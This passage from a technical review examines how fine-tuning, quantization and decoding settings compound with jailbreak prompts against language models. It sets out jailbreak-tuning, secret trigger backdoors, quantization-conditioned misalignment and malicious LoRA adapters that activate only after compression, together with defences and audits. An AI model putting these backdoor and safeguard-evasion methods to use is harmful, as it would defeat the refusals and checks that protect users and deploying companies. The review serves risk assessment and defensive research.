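- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference for one answer over another.
- KL-regularized fine-tuning penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the original model.
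- Conditional fine-tuning puts a control marker before the input during training and again when people use the model.
- Inoculation prompting explicitly asks for bad behaviour in some of the training prompts, so that the model will associate such behaviour with being asked for it.

The training material covered school mathematics (a dataset called GSM8K), engineering, law and cybersecurity. After various amounts of training, the researchers tested each model with five well-known jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT. At 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the training objective made little difference to the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the starting model. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, success rates differed by objective. For a role-playing jailbreak called DAN, supervised fine-tuning and DPO led to the highest success rates and ORPO to the lowest.

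The paper's summary recommends ORPO and KL-regularized tuning for limiting vulnerability. It also describes inoculation prompting as a practical default that is safer than supervised fine-tuning and just as good at the task. The averages over all five jailbreaks and all amounts of training give a different picture:

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
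| Supervised | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Conditional | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL-regularized | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

In mathematics, KL-regularized tuning was the worst of the six objectives, and its error range (±1.6 points) doesn't overlap with that of supervised fine-tuning (±1.2 points). Inoculation prompting was also worse than supervised fine-tuning, but their error ranges overlap. In the other three subjects, the margins of error are 1.7 to 1.9 points, about as large as the gap between the best and worst objectives.

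Averaging over different amounts of training can't explain the contradiction. If KL-regularized tuning had started level with supervised fine-tuning and then become vulnerable more slowly, its average would be lower, not higher. KL-regularized tuning may protect against DAN but not against some of the other four jailbreaks. That would matter for the shared-margin account, which predicts that a given change shifts the log-odds by a similar amount for every prompt. A mistake in the table or the summary would also explain the contradiction.

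The formula for KL-regularized tuning is another reason for doubt. The paper describes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but the printed formula subtracts that penalty from a quantity that training minimizes, which would reward drift. This is probably a misprint. The weight on the penalty was only 0.001, so it may have had little effect whether it was added or subtracted.

ORPO's result in mathematics is the best evidence that the objective matters, but the comparison wasn't quite even. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected examples for DPO and ORPO, which gave those methods information about safety that supervised fine-tuning didn't receive. DPO got the same kind of information without a similar benefit, so the extra examples can't be the whole explanation. Few companies would accept ORPO's loss of accuracy for its small gain in safety over inoculation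 prompting. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, ORPO solved 60.0% of the problems and had an attack success rate of 8.7%, while inoculation prompting solved 73.5% and had a rate of 9.3%.

The most useful result for a firm doing a small fine-tuning job is probably that the choice of starting model mattered more than the objective. The experiment doesn't show whether the fine-tuning compounded with the jailbreak prompts. The paper gives success rates for direct requests only in a graph, and its printed averages for the jailbreaks combine several amounts of training, so the two can't be used in the same calculation.

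### Fine-tuning aimed at one prompt

So far, the fine-tuning has been unrelated to the jailbreak prompts. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when someone deliberately trains a model to comply with harmful requests that come with a particular prompt. The researchers, most of them at the safety organisation FAR.AI, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that customers could fine-tune, along with two open models. They scored the answers to 60 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully helpful).

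Their experiments separate the effects of the training and the prompt:

| Fine-tuning | Prompt used in the test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | Jailbreak prompt | Limited in most cases |
| Plain harmful examples | Direct request | Varied widely between models |
| Plain harmful examples | Jailbreak prompt | Stronger than a direct request, weaker than a matched pair |
| Aimed at a jailbreak prompt | Direct request | Little effect on GPT-4 |
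| Aimed at a jailbreak prompt | The same jailbreak prompt | Usually the strongest |

Matching the tuning to the jailbreak prompt can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-4. With the smallest share of harmful data tested on that model, GPT-4 still refused 94.8% of direct requests after plain harmful tuning. After tuning aimed at a jailbreak prompt called Skeleton, it refused 52.1% of requests that included the prompt. The average harmfulness score was 0.03 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. The gap in refusals stayed between 41 and 47 percentage points when training continued for one or two more passes through the data.

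The Skeleton prompt has little effect by itself. When the training data contained no harmful examples, the prompt lowered GPT-4's refusal rate by only about two percentage points, or roughly one request in 60.

The prompt doesn't have to be a jailbreak for this to work. Murphy and colleagues also ran the training with a bland passage that asks the model to behave normally. GPT-4 then refused only 39.2% of harmful requests that included the passage, a lower rate than with Skeleton. With GPT-4o, adding a harmless instruction about writing style to both the training and the test raised the harmfulness score from about 0.35 to at least 0.7.

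A matched jailbreak prompt works partly as a backdoor, a phrase that triggers behaviour learned in training, but its wording still matters. In the study, prompts that worked better on the original models also tended to work better after matched tuning. Murphy and colleagues warn that this correlation rests on few data points, because most of the prompts barely worked on the original models.

The general pattern had exceptions. For the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, tuning aimed at a phrase that wasn't a jailbreak didn't consistently do more damage than plain harmful tuning. When training was very light, none of the methods had much effect, and when it was very heavy, all of them removed nearly all refusals. Matching the tuning to the prompt therefore matters most with moderate training, when someone can make only a limited change to the model.

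Matched tuning also did little harm to the models' general abilities. On a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, three of the four OpenAI models performed about as well as before, while GPT-4.1 mini clearly got worse. An attacker who uses a matched pair may therefore avoid much of the jailbreak tax that elaborate prompts impose.

### Why the match makes this a chain

Matched tuning has the same structure as the Ivanti attack, in which neither flaw was enough alone. Without the prompt, the tuned GPT-4 refused nearly as often as it would have with no training on harmful examples, and the prompt had almost no effect on the model before tuning. In an attack graph, the two meet at an AND join, so removing either one blocks this path to a harmful answer.

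Ordinary fine-tuning that weakens refusal makes an attack more likely to succeed, but it isn't a precondition, because some prompts already work on the original model.

The choice of baseline hardly matters for a matched pair. If the tuning doesn't change the success rate of direct requests (*a* = *o*), all three baselines, corrected for *o*, predict a joint rate of *b*, the prompt's success rate on the original model. For GPT-4 and Skeleton that would be a few percent, but the tuned GPT-4 failed to refuse 47.9% of the time when given the prompt. Failing to refuse isn't the same as giving a useful harmful answer, but the gap is far too large for a different scale to remove.

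A simple shared margin can't explain this either. In the linear account of refusal, the prompt and the fine-tuning would each barely change the score alone, and nearly all of the change would come from the mixed term Δ*w*·Δ*h*. Accidental fine-tuning may still lower the shared margin for every prompt, but training can also produce a change that helps one prompt get past refusal without helping others.

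Safety tests can therefore miss the effect of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo so that a few meaningless words would act as a trigger. Without the trigger, the model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of direct requests, compared with 1.8% before fine-tuning, so an auditor might well have approved it. With the trigger, the rate was 63.3%. Adding more direct requests to the audit wouldn't have helped, and neither would standard jailbreak prompts unless one happened to resemble the trigger.

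The insurer's customers are unlikely to benefit from such a chain by luck, because someone has to put the association into the model and someone has to know the prompt. One person could do both, either by using a company's fine-tuning service or by publishing a tampered model and waiting for others to deploy it. Murphy and colleagues' results therefore show that a fine-tune and a prompt can compound severely when an attacker designs them together, but not that harmless fine-tuning compounds with prompts that strangers find online.

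### Defences during and after fine-tuning

The simplest defence is to mix examples of refusal into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers rated most harmful fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still about four times the original model's 5.5%. The method had a larger effect when the training data was deliberately harmful. There, 100 refusal examples cut the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, but this required one refusal example for every harmful one.

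Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorAlign*, got more out of fewer examples by turning the backdoor to the defender's advantage. The provider of a fine-tuning service adds a secret string of random tokens to a handful of safety examples, so that the model learns to associate the string with refusing harmful requests. When customers later use the model, the provider silently puts the same string before every conversation. The researchers tested this against training on 100 harmful examples, with these attack success rates for direct requests:

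| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, no defence | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| With 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| With 11 safety examples and the secret string | 3.6% | 14.9% |

The defence restored Llama 2's safety almost completely and GPT-3.5 Turbo's only partly. The rates are approximate because successful attacks were identified using a list of refusal phrases, but a separate harmfulness score from GPT-4 gave the same ranking. The method depends on the provider running the model, because anyone who obtained the weights could leave out the secret string. Similarly, an attacker who doesn't know the trigger can't use a matched backdoor.

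Another approach is to repair the model after the customer's training has finished. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, compared several defences on three open models with about 7 billion parameters. Their own method compares the internal representation of each harmful request in the fine-tuned model, *e*′, with its representation in the original model, *e*. It then trains the fine-tuned model to reduce the average distance between them,

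loss = (1/*N*) Σ distance(*e*′ᵢ, *e*ᵢ)

over *N* harmful requests. This needs no harmful answers, only the requests and a copy of the original model. Gong and colleagues found it the most effective defence for models that stay on a provider's servers, even after several rounds of attack and repair.

Two other defences in the same comparison were inadequate. Filters that screen training data for harmful content missed enough examples to weaken the model's refusals. Removing harmful knowledge from a model before release made the original model safer but didn't protect it from later fine-tuning.

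*Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang et al., 2026) describes a method meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss, which is close to zero for anything the model already does well. The provider therefore attaches a temporary module that makes the model comply with harmful requests while the customer's training runs. Harmful examples then barely change the weights, and the training mostly affects the customer's own task. Afterwards the provider removes the module and adds another that strengthens refusal, adjusted to interfere as little as possible with what the model learned from the customer.

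Ham and colleagues report that when 10% of the training data was harmful, fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gave fewer harmful answers and better accuracy with their method than with standard fine-tuning. School mathematics is an easy case for keeping a task separate from refusal, because its questions look nothing like harmful requests. The training set for a medical or security assistant would contain many legitimate questions that resemble harmful ones, which would make the separation harder.

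Some defences protect only part of an answer. Penalizing changes to the first five tokens kept Llama 2 safe in the 2024 study of shallow alignment, but *Safety Offset Learning* cites a later fine-tuning attack that gets around such defences. The defences that did best in these tests also require the provider to control the training or the finished model, so they can't stop someone who downloads the weights and trains them at home.

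Researchers have tried to solve that problem with tamper resistance, which means training a model so that later changes to its weights can't easily remove its safeguards. Murphy and colleagues reviewed this work in 2025 and concluded that, despite many proposals, nobody had shown a method to be robust. They advise developers to assume that someone will remove all the safeguards from any model that others can fine-tune, and to establish before release that the model couldn't cause severe harm without them.

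## Quantization as a precondition

People fine-tune a model to change what it does, but they quantize it to save memory and hope its behaviour stays the same. A company that tests fine-tuned models might therefore see no reason to test quantized ones. In experiments, some quantized models refuse almost exactly as often as before, while others refuse far less.

### How rounding works

Developers usually release a model with 16 bits for each weight. Quantizing it to *b* bits replaces every weight *w* with one of 2^*b* allowed values. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, give the formula for the simplest method:

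Q(*w*) = *s* × clip(round(*w*/*s*), −2^(*b*−1), 2^(*b*−1) − 1)

Here *s* is the spacing between allowed values, and the weights in a group share the same *s*. Dividing a weight by *s* and rounding gives a whole number, and clipping keeps that number within the range *b* bits can hold. The computer stores the whole number and multiplies it by *s* when it uses the weight.

Take a weight of 0.35 in a group whose largest weight is 1.00, with *s* chosen so that 1.00 gets the largest whole number:

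| Bits | Whole numbers available | Spacing | 0.35 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −128 to 127 | 1/127 | 44/127 = 0.346 | 0.004 |
| 4 | −8 to 7 | 1/7 | 2/7 = 0.286 | 0.064 |
| 2 | −2 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.350 |

At 2 bits, every weight in this group between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes zero.

Practical methods do better than this. GPTQ adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded to compensate for the errors it has already made. AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most, then rescales them so they lose less precision. AQLM and QuIP# round several weights together, which helps at very low precision. Many people who run models on their own computers use GGUF, a file format with its own family of rounding schemes.

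### Why a small error could change a refusal

Standard quantization methods try to keep a model's outputs or internal values close to the original. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* that this goal does not include preserving refusals. A quantized model can predict ordinary text about as well as before and still refuse less often.

The refusal margin suggests how this could happen. If compression lowered every request's score by 0.2 in the earlier logistic example, where the average score was 2.0, direct requests would succeed 2.7% of the time instead of 1.8%. A test with 50 requests would almost certainly miss that increase. The jailbreak prompt's success rate would rise from 19.8% to 26.9%.

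Random errors mostly cancel out, so rounding needn't lower the scores at all. But the errors don't change after the model is compressed, so the same ones affect every request. If they happen to make the model more likely to comply with one harmful request, they may well do the same for similar requests.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for such damage inside 17 full-precision, AWQ and GPTQ models. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. Quantization rotated the refusal direction by at most about 14 degrees. Neither measurement distinguished the models that had lost much of their refusal from those that had kept it. Harmful requests could produce less activation along the refusal direction even if the direction itself stayed the same, but Kadadekar left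 measuring that activation for later work.

### Automated attacks on compressed Llama models

The study that attacked public fine-tunes with TAP also attacked GGUF copies of three Llama chat models. Kumar and colleagues report these success rates on their 50 requests:

| Model | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48% | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | 62% | 44% | 50% | 96% |
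| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 42% | 86% |

The abstract of the first version, from April 2024, said that quantization significantly reduces resistance to jailbreaks. The abstract of the third version, from September 2024, said that the effects vary, which fits the table better. The conclusion still says that 4-bit and 8-bit models were more resistant than the originals, but neither quantized copy of Llama 2 was.

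The increases at 2 bits range from 22 to 42 points, and all exceed their margins of error of about 15 points. At 4 and 8 bits, the margin is about 19 points, and only the two decreases for Llama-3.1 exceed it, one of them barely.

The decrease at 8 bits is also hard to explain by rounding, which changes the weights very little at that precision. Kumar and colleagues ran the original models on a cloud server and the quantized ones on an Apple computer, so the software probably differed too, and may have formatted prompts differently. Comparing the 8-bit and 2-bit copies avoids this problem, because both ran on the same machine. TAP's success rate was 30 to 52 points higher on the 2-bit copies.

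A lower success rate could also result from poorer answers rather than more refusals. The judge would probably score a vague or confused answer lower than a clear one, and those low scores could misdirect TAP's search. The study reports neither how often the models refused nor how good their answers were. This explanation is more plausible at 4 bits than at 8, because 8-bit models usually lose little ability.

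### Precision, method and model

Later studies tested more methods, mostly with direct requests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers to 0.3% of requests at full precision. After compression the rates were:

| Precision | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 bits | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
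| 3 bits | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% |
| 2 bits | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% |

All the methods except AWQ also fine-tuned the model on sample conversations. That training may explain much of the damage at higher precision, since QLoRA did almost as badly at 8 bits as at 4, but it can't explain why the success rate also rose with AWQ at 8 bits. The choice of conversations mattered too. With AQLM at 4 bits, replacing harmless examples with ten harmful ones raised the success rate from 18.5% to 77.4%.

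How much safety a model loses to quantization depends on the method and the model, not just the number of bits. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods on 1,067 difficult questions. At 4 bits, QUIK left Llama-3.1-8B as safe as before, with 93% safe answers, but lowered Mistral-7B from 85% to 76%. That was Mistral's worst result among the three 4-bit methods, and AWQ gave its best. For Llama, AQLM at 2 bits gave more safe answers (89%) than QuIP# did at 4 (84%).

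Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, 2026) tested English, Korean and Arabic and found that quantization weakened safety more outside English.

Kadadekar's audit covered six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Among the GGUF copies, the largest change in refusal was under 3 points at 4 bits or more, and 16 points at 2 bits. Among the AWQ and GPTQ copies, all at 4 bits, the largest change was over 50 points. In seven of those 11 copies, a measure of text quality held steady or improved while refusal fell by 12 to 68 points. A company that tested safety only if quality had dropped would have approved all seven.

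Some of this loss may come from differences in software rather than from rounding. The smallest Llama model's quality score rose by about 8 points after AWQ and GPTQ, which is strange because rounding discards information. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files with different software from the other copies, so prompts may have reached the models in different forms. A company using the same software would still get the less safe model, but changing the software might improve safety more than changing the precision.

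Most of these results indicate that 2-bit compression is risky and that an ability test can't replace a safety test. They also indicate that a safety result for one model and method doesn't carry over to another, especially at 4 bits. The evidence at 8 bits is mostly reassuring, though Chen and colleagues' results are the main exception.

### Direct requests and jailbreak prompts on the same models

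To find out whether compression and jailbreak prompts compound, an experimenter needs to test requests with and without jailbreak prompts on both the original and compressed models. Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) did this in *HarmLevelBench* with Vicuna-13B, an older open chat model, before and after compressing it with AWQ. They used 56 questions, and people judged the answers. For the automated attacks, they ran a new search against the compressed model.

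The last column below shows what to expect if compression acted like noise in the weights and doubled the spread of the refusal scores, which would halve all the log-odds.

| Prompt | Original | After AWQ | Predicted from doubled spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 33.9% | 44.6% | 41.7% |
| Misleading context | 30.6% | 28.6% | 39.9% |
| Role play | 69.6% | 69.6% | 60.2% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 80.4% | 67.3% | 66.9% |
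| PAIR | 94.6% | 85.7% | 80.7% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 92.9% | none |
| GCG | 92.9% | 66.1% | 78.3% |

Direct requests became more successful and the strongest attacks became less so. A uniform drop in scores doesn't explain this, because it would have raised every success rate. The result also violates the assumption of monotonicity. The doubled spread correctly predicts the general pattern. Its individual predictions miss by up to 12 points, but with only 56 questions the measurements have margins of error of about 9 to 13 points. The increase for direct requests could also be due to chance.

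Some of the apparent protection disappears when the attacker searches for new prompts against the compressed model. PAIR prompts written for the original model succeeded on 66.1% of questions after AWQ, while a new search succeeded on 85.7%. For GCG, the corresponding rates were 42.9% and 66.1%. A company that tests a compressed model only with prompts that worked on the original will underestimate the risk.

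Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, made the same four measurements on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, with a prompt suffix designed to work on the 4-bit version and fail on the original. On 426 requests that they had not used to design it, a language-model judge found these rates of harmful compliance:

| | Direct request | With the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 35.9% | 32.6% |
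| 4 bits | 44.1% | 46.2% |

Compression added 8.2 points for direct requests and 13.6 points with the suffix. The difference of 5.4 points has a margin of error of about 9, and the excess in log-odds is 0.23 with a margin of 0.39. The experiment therefore doesn't establish compounding, even though the suffix was aimed specifically at the compressed model.

A second judge, which only checked for typical refusal phrases, gave a very different result. With the suffix, the 4-bit model complied 80.1% of the time, and the compounding was 27.5 points. Agnihotri and colleagues explain that the suffix mostly made the model sound compliant, and that only some of those answers contained anything harmful.

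### Broken answers that count as compliance

Their results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B show how far poor answers can distort a safety test. Quantizing the model to 4 bits raised the rate of harmful compliance on 450 requests from 56.7% to 77.6%, but it also raised the share of answers that a repetition check marked as incoherent from 3.1% to 42%.

At 4 bits these two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 19.6% of the answers counted as both incoherent and compliant. Only 58% of the answers were coherent, so at most 58% were both coherent and harmful, compared with at least 53.6% at full precision. Coherent harmful answers therefore rose by at most about 4 points, and the other 17 or so points of the increase came from answers full of repeated text. The repetition check is crude, and a repetitive answer can still be harmful, but the headline figure is a poor measure of what an attacker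 gains.

Human raters can separate garbled answers from unsafe ones, as five linguists did in Kharinaev and colleagues' study. When QuIP# compressed Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits, garbled answers rose from 0.7% to 6.3% and unsafe answers rose from 7.4% to 13.5%. So severe compression can make a model both less coherent and more harmful.

### Models that misbehave only when compressed

So far, any harm from quantization has been accidental. Rounding also lets someone hide a fault on purpose, because it maps many different weights to the same value. In the example above, 0.30 and 0.35 both become 0.286 at 4 bits. Two models can therefore behave differently at full precision and almost identically once quantized, even if one was safe before quantization.

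*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) introduced this threat for language models. *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (Dong, Li and Guo, 2025) applied it to refusal in an attack called Q-Misalign. The tampered models kept their safety behaviour at full precision, but jailbreaks succeeded more than 90% of the time after quantization. Dong and colleagues also designed the fault to survive later fine-tuning, so a company can't count on its own training to remove it.

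A tampered model may even look unusually safe before quantization. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) reports a success rate of 2.5% for one such model before quantization and a sharp rise afterwards. The same method could make quantized models refuse harmless requests (73% success) or insert advertisements (76%).

In an attack graph, the tampering and the quantization meet at an AND join, meaning the attack needs both, just as it can need both a fine-tune and the jailbreak prompt matched to it. Here, though, the company completes the chain itself by compressing the model for ordinary reasons. The attacker doesn't need to be present, and anyone who later types a harmful request can benefit. To find the fault, the company has to test the compressed copy, because testing the published weights won't reveal it, however many jailbreak prompts the test includes.

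Lower precision can also make an attack harder. In *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025) corrupted a model's stored weights directly. With up to 25 changes, this attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on 16-bit models, less than 50% on 8-bit integer models and less than 20% on 8-bit floating-point models.

### Adapters on a quantized model

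A company that trusts its base model may still download an adapter, a small file of added LoRA weights, from a stranger. Li, Zhu and colleagues showed in November 2026 that a malicious adapter can behave well on the full-precision base model but badly once the company quantizes that model. The attacker doesn't have to modify the base model or know exactly how the company will quantize it.

They built adapters for three tasks in which a model makes one specific decision. In content moderation, for example, the adapter was supposed to label certain requests unsafe, and the attacker wanted it to label them safe. The table shows how often each adapter made the attacker's choice on the targeted inputs, using five 4-bit methods:

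| Task | Full precision | 4-bit base |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 7.3% | 47.7–94.0% |
| Judging the tone of financial text | 1.3% | 94.3–100% |
| Choosing a software function | 0% | 88.0–97.6% |

A benign moderation adapter made the same mistake 7% to 10% of the time on the quantized bases, so ordinary rounding error doesn't explain the result. With an 8-bit base, the malicious adapters succeeded only 12% to 16% of the time. Simple statistics of their weights almost matched those of benign adapters' weights.

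The moderation result matters especially to the insurer because every route through its attack graph passes through the output filter. If that filter were a malicious adapter, quantizing its base model could disable the filter without any change to the assistant.

Li, Zhu and colleagues propose a paired audit to detect this. The company runs the same test inputs through the adapter on both versions of the base, then calculates for each group of inputs

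new error rate = (right at full precision and wrong after quantization) / (all inputs in the group)

The audit rejects the adapter if new errors in any group exceed a limit set in advance. Because it counts only new errors, improvements elsewhere can't hide them, as they could in an overall accuracy score. The audit caught the malicious adapters in 99% to 100% of trials and wrongly rejected benign ones in at most 4%. These tests included the kind of inputs the attacker had targeted, and a company that didn't think to include them could still miss the fault. Companies would also need to repeat the audit whenever they changed the compression.

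They also tried to repair the adapters. Removing the smallest 30% of an adapter's weights left most of the attack intact. Retraining the adapter on the quantized base with at most 256 trusted examples lowered the attack's average success rate from 75.3% to 5.9% for moderation, and to below 1% for the other two tasks.

### Safer compression and later repairs

One approach is to leave the most important weights alone. Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight θ by

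SafeScore(θ) = *I*_safe(θ) − β × *I*_gen(θ)

where *I*_safe measures how sensitive a safety loss is to the weight, *I*_gen does the same for general text, and β sets the balance between them. Each *I* is an average squared gradient. They add a similar score for fairness, keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and store the rest at 4.

Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea on Llama 2. Under one altered sampling setting, the success rate was 25.1% for the original model, 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ, and 25.0% when the safety-critical weights stayed at 16 bits. However, protecting their default share of 60% of the weights would raise the average to 11.2 bits per weight and reduce the memory savings from 75% to 30%.

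Other methods change the goal of compression. Wee and colleagues add a term to the quantization loss, meant to preserve aligned behaviour without special safety data. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a method that keeps the activations for harmless inputs close to their original values while pushing those for harmful inputs away from a classifier's decision boundary. This can widen the refusal margin during compression only if the classifier's boundary resembles the one that governs the model's refusals.

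A company can also patch a model after compression. Chen and colleagues' method, Q-resafe, sends prompts to the original and compressed models and uses preference training to make the compressed model favour the original's answers. It updates only the weights that seem most important for safety. Updating 60% of the weights in a 4-bit Llama 2 lowered the success rate from 42.2% to 1.8%, but updating 20% left it at 13.9%. This result fits poorly with the paper's premise that safety depends on a small fraction of the weights. Ordinary preference training on all the weights restored safety equally well, though it took three to eight times as long.

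Patching has limits at very low precision, where the repaired 2-bit model still gave harmful answers 12.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues tested their patches with direct requests and altered sampling, but not with jailbreak prompts. A patch could make the model refuse direct requests again, but by too small a margin to withstand a jailbreak.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MOMAT*, leave the compressed model unchanged and put a filter designed for small devices in front of it. A separate model with 0.3 billion parameters turns each prompt into a list of numbers. The system compares that list with stored examples of harmful and harmless prompts, grouped by topic, and a small classifier decides whether to block the prompt. According to the October 2026 paper, MOMAT matches leading defences without refusing more harmless requests, and special memory hardware makes the search for similar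 examples millions of times faster than on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap small computer. Because the filter doesn't use the compressed model's weights, rounding errors in those weights can't weaken it. But a company that also quantized the filter's model to save memory would have to test the filter again.

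## Decoding settings and repeated attempts

Fine-tuning and quantization alter a model's weights, but decoding settings affect only how the software picks each token. Changing these settings often raises the chance of a harmful answer only slightly, from a very low level. That increase matters a great deal to an attacker who asks fifty times, though hardly at all to one who asks once.

### From probabilities to text

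A model gives every possible next token *i* a logit *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the logits into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1 these are the probabilities the model learned in training. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most likely token each time, which is called greedy decoding.

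Suppose an answer can open only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The log-odds of "Sure" are then the difference between the two logits divided by *T*, so doubling the temperature halves the log-odds:

| Temperature | Chance of "Sure", direct request | Chance of "Sure", strong jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 98.8% |
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 81.2% |
| 2.0 | 9.1% | 75.0% |

Raising the sampling temperature makes weak attacks succeed more often and strong attacks succeed less often. Noise in the model's weights has the same effect if it doubles the spread of refusal scores.

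Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before choosing one. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens. Top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the example, a top-*p* of 0.95 rules out "Sure" for direct requests at temperature 1, because "Sorry" alone has 99%. At temperature 2, "Sorry" has only 90.9%, so "Sure" remains available with its 9.1% chance if the software applies the temperature first. An operator who checked top-*p* at one temperature could therefore lose its protection by changing the temperature.

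Top-*k* gives no such protection, because it keeps *k* tokens however unlikely they are. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes a search for harmful answers among those a given decoding setting allows. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search succeeded more than 90% of the time with top-*k*, whatever the value of *k*, and notably less often with top-*p*. This shows that such answers exist, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would get one.

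### Changing only the settings

In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed that varying the decoding settings could bypass the safety training of open models without any jailbreak prompt. Chu and colleagues later repeated the method on their 160 forbidden questions. They generated 50 answers to each question under 50 different settings, and counted the attack on that question as successful if any answer was harmful.

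| Model | One ordinary answer | Any of 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 44% |

The second column mixes the effect of unusual settings with the effect of making 50 attempts. Llama 2 initially refused 69% of the questions. If each of those questions had a 1.8% chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt, 50 attempts would produce the whole increase. For Llama 3.1, the corresponding chance is below 0.2%, and the five-point increase is within the experiment's error.

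Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, separated the two effects on newer models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three sizes of Gemma 4. They found the prompts that each of seven models refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to each prompt at temperature 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the sampled answers were still refusals. The lowest refusal rate was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on one of the three test sets. But depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal.

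Losing a refusal isn't always harmful, since models also refuse some innocent questions and an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless. But the cause of these lost refusals fits the account of shallow alignment. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful requests in one test set, and 87 of those refusals opened with the same words. At temperature 2.0, 43% of its sampled answers to refused prompts diverged from the greedy wording within four tokens.

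Most applications use temperatures below 2.0, and refusals vary at these lower settings too. *The Instability of Safety* reports that, across four open models, the share of prompts whose outcome flipped between refusal and compliance rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.

There is little evidence on how decoding settings combine with changes to the weights. Chen and colleagues' success rates for Llama 2 allow a rough test. The rate was 0.3% originally, 17.4% after 4-bit AWQ quantization, 25.1% under an altered sampling setting and 42.4% with both changes. Adding the two separate increases in percentage points predicts 42.2%, while adding them in log-odds predicts 96%. If both experiments used the same requests, the two effects were roughly additive in percentage points.

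### Temperature and jailbreak prompts

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested three jailbreak methods on Llama-2-7B at several temperatures. One method, which searches for a suffix using the model's output probabilities, succeeded on 1 of 50 requests (2%) at temperature 0 and 10 of 50 (20%) at temperature 1. Another method, PAIR, showed no clear trend with temperature, and its success rate never exceeded 18%.

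The temperature also changed how much the system prompt mattered. At temperature 0, the suffix method's success rate ranged from 10% to 58%, depending on the personality the system prompt gave the model. These differences shrank as the temperature rose, as expected if a higher temperature pulls every rate towards the middle. But for AutoDAN, the third method, they grew. Park and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN's prompts determine the answer so strongly at temperature 0 that the personality can't affect it until sampling at a higher temperature weakens their influence.

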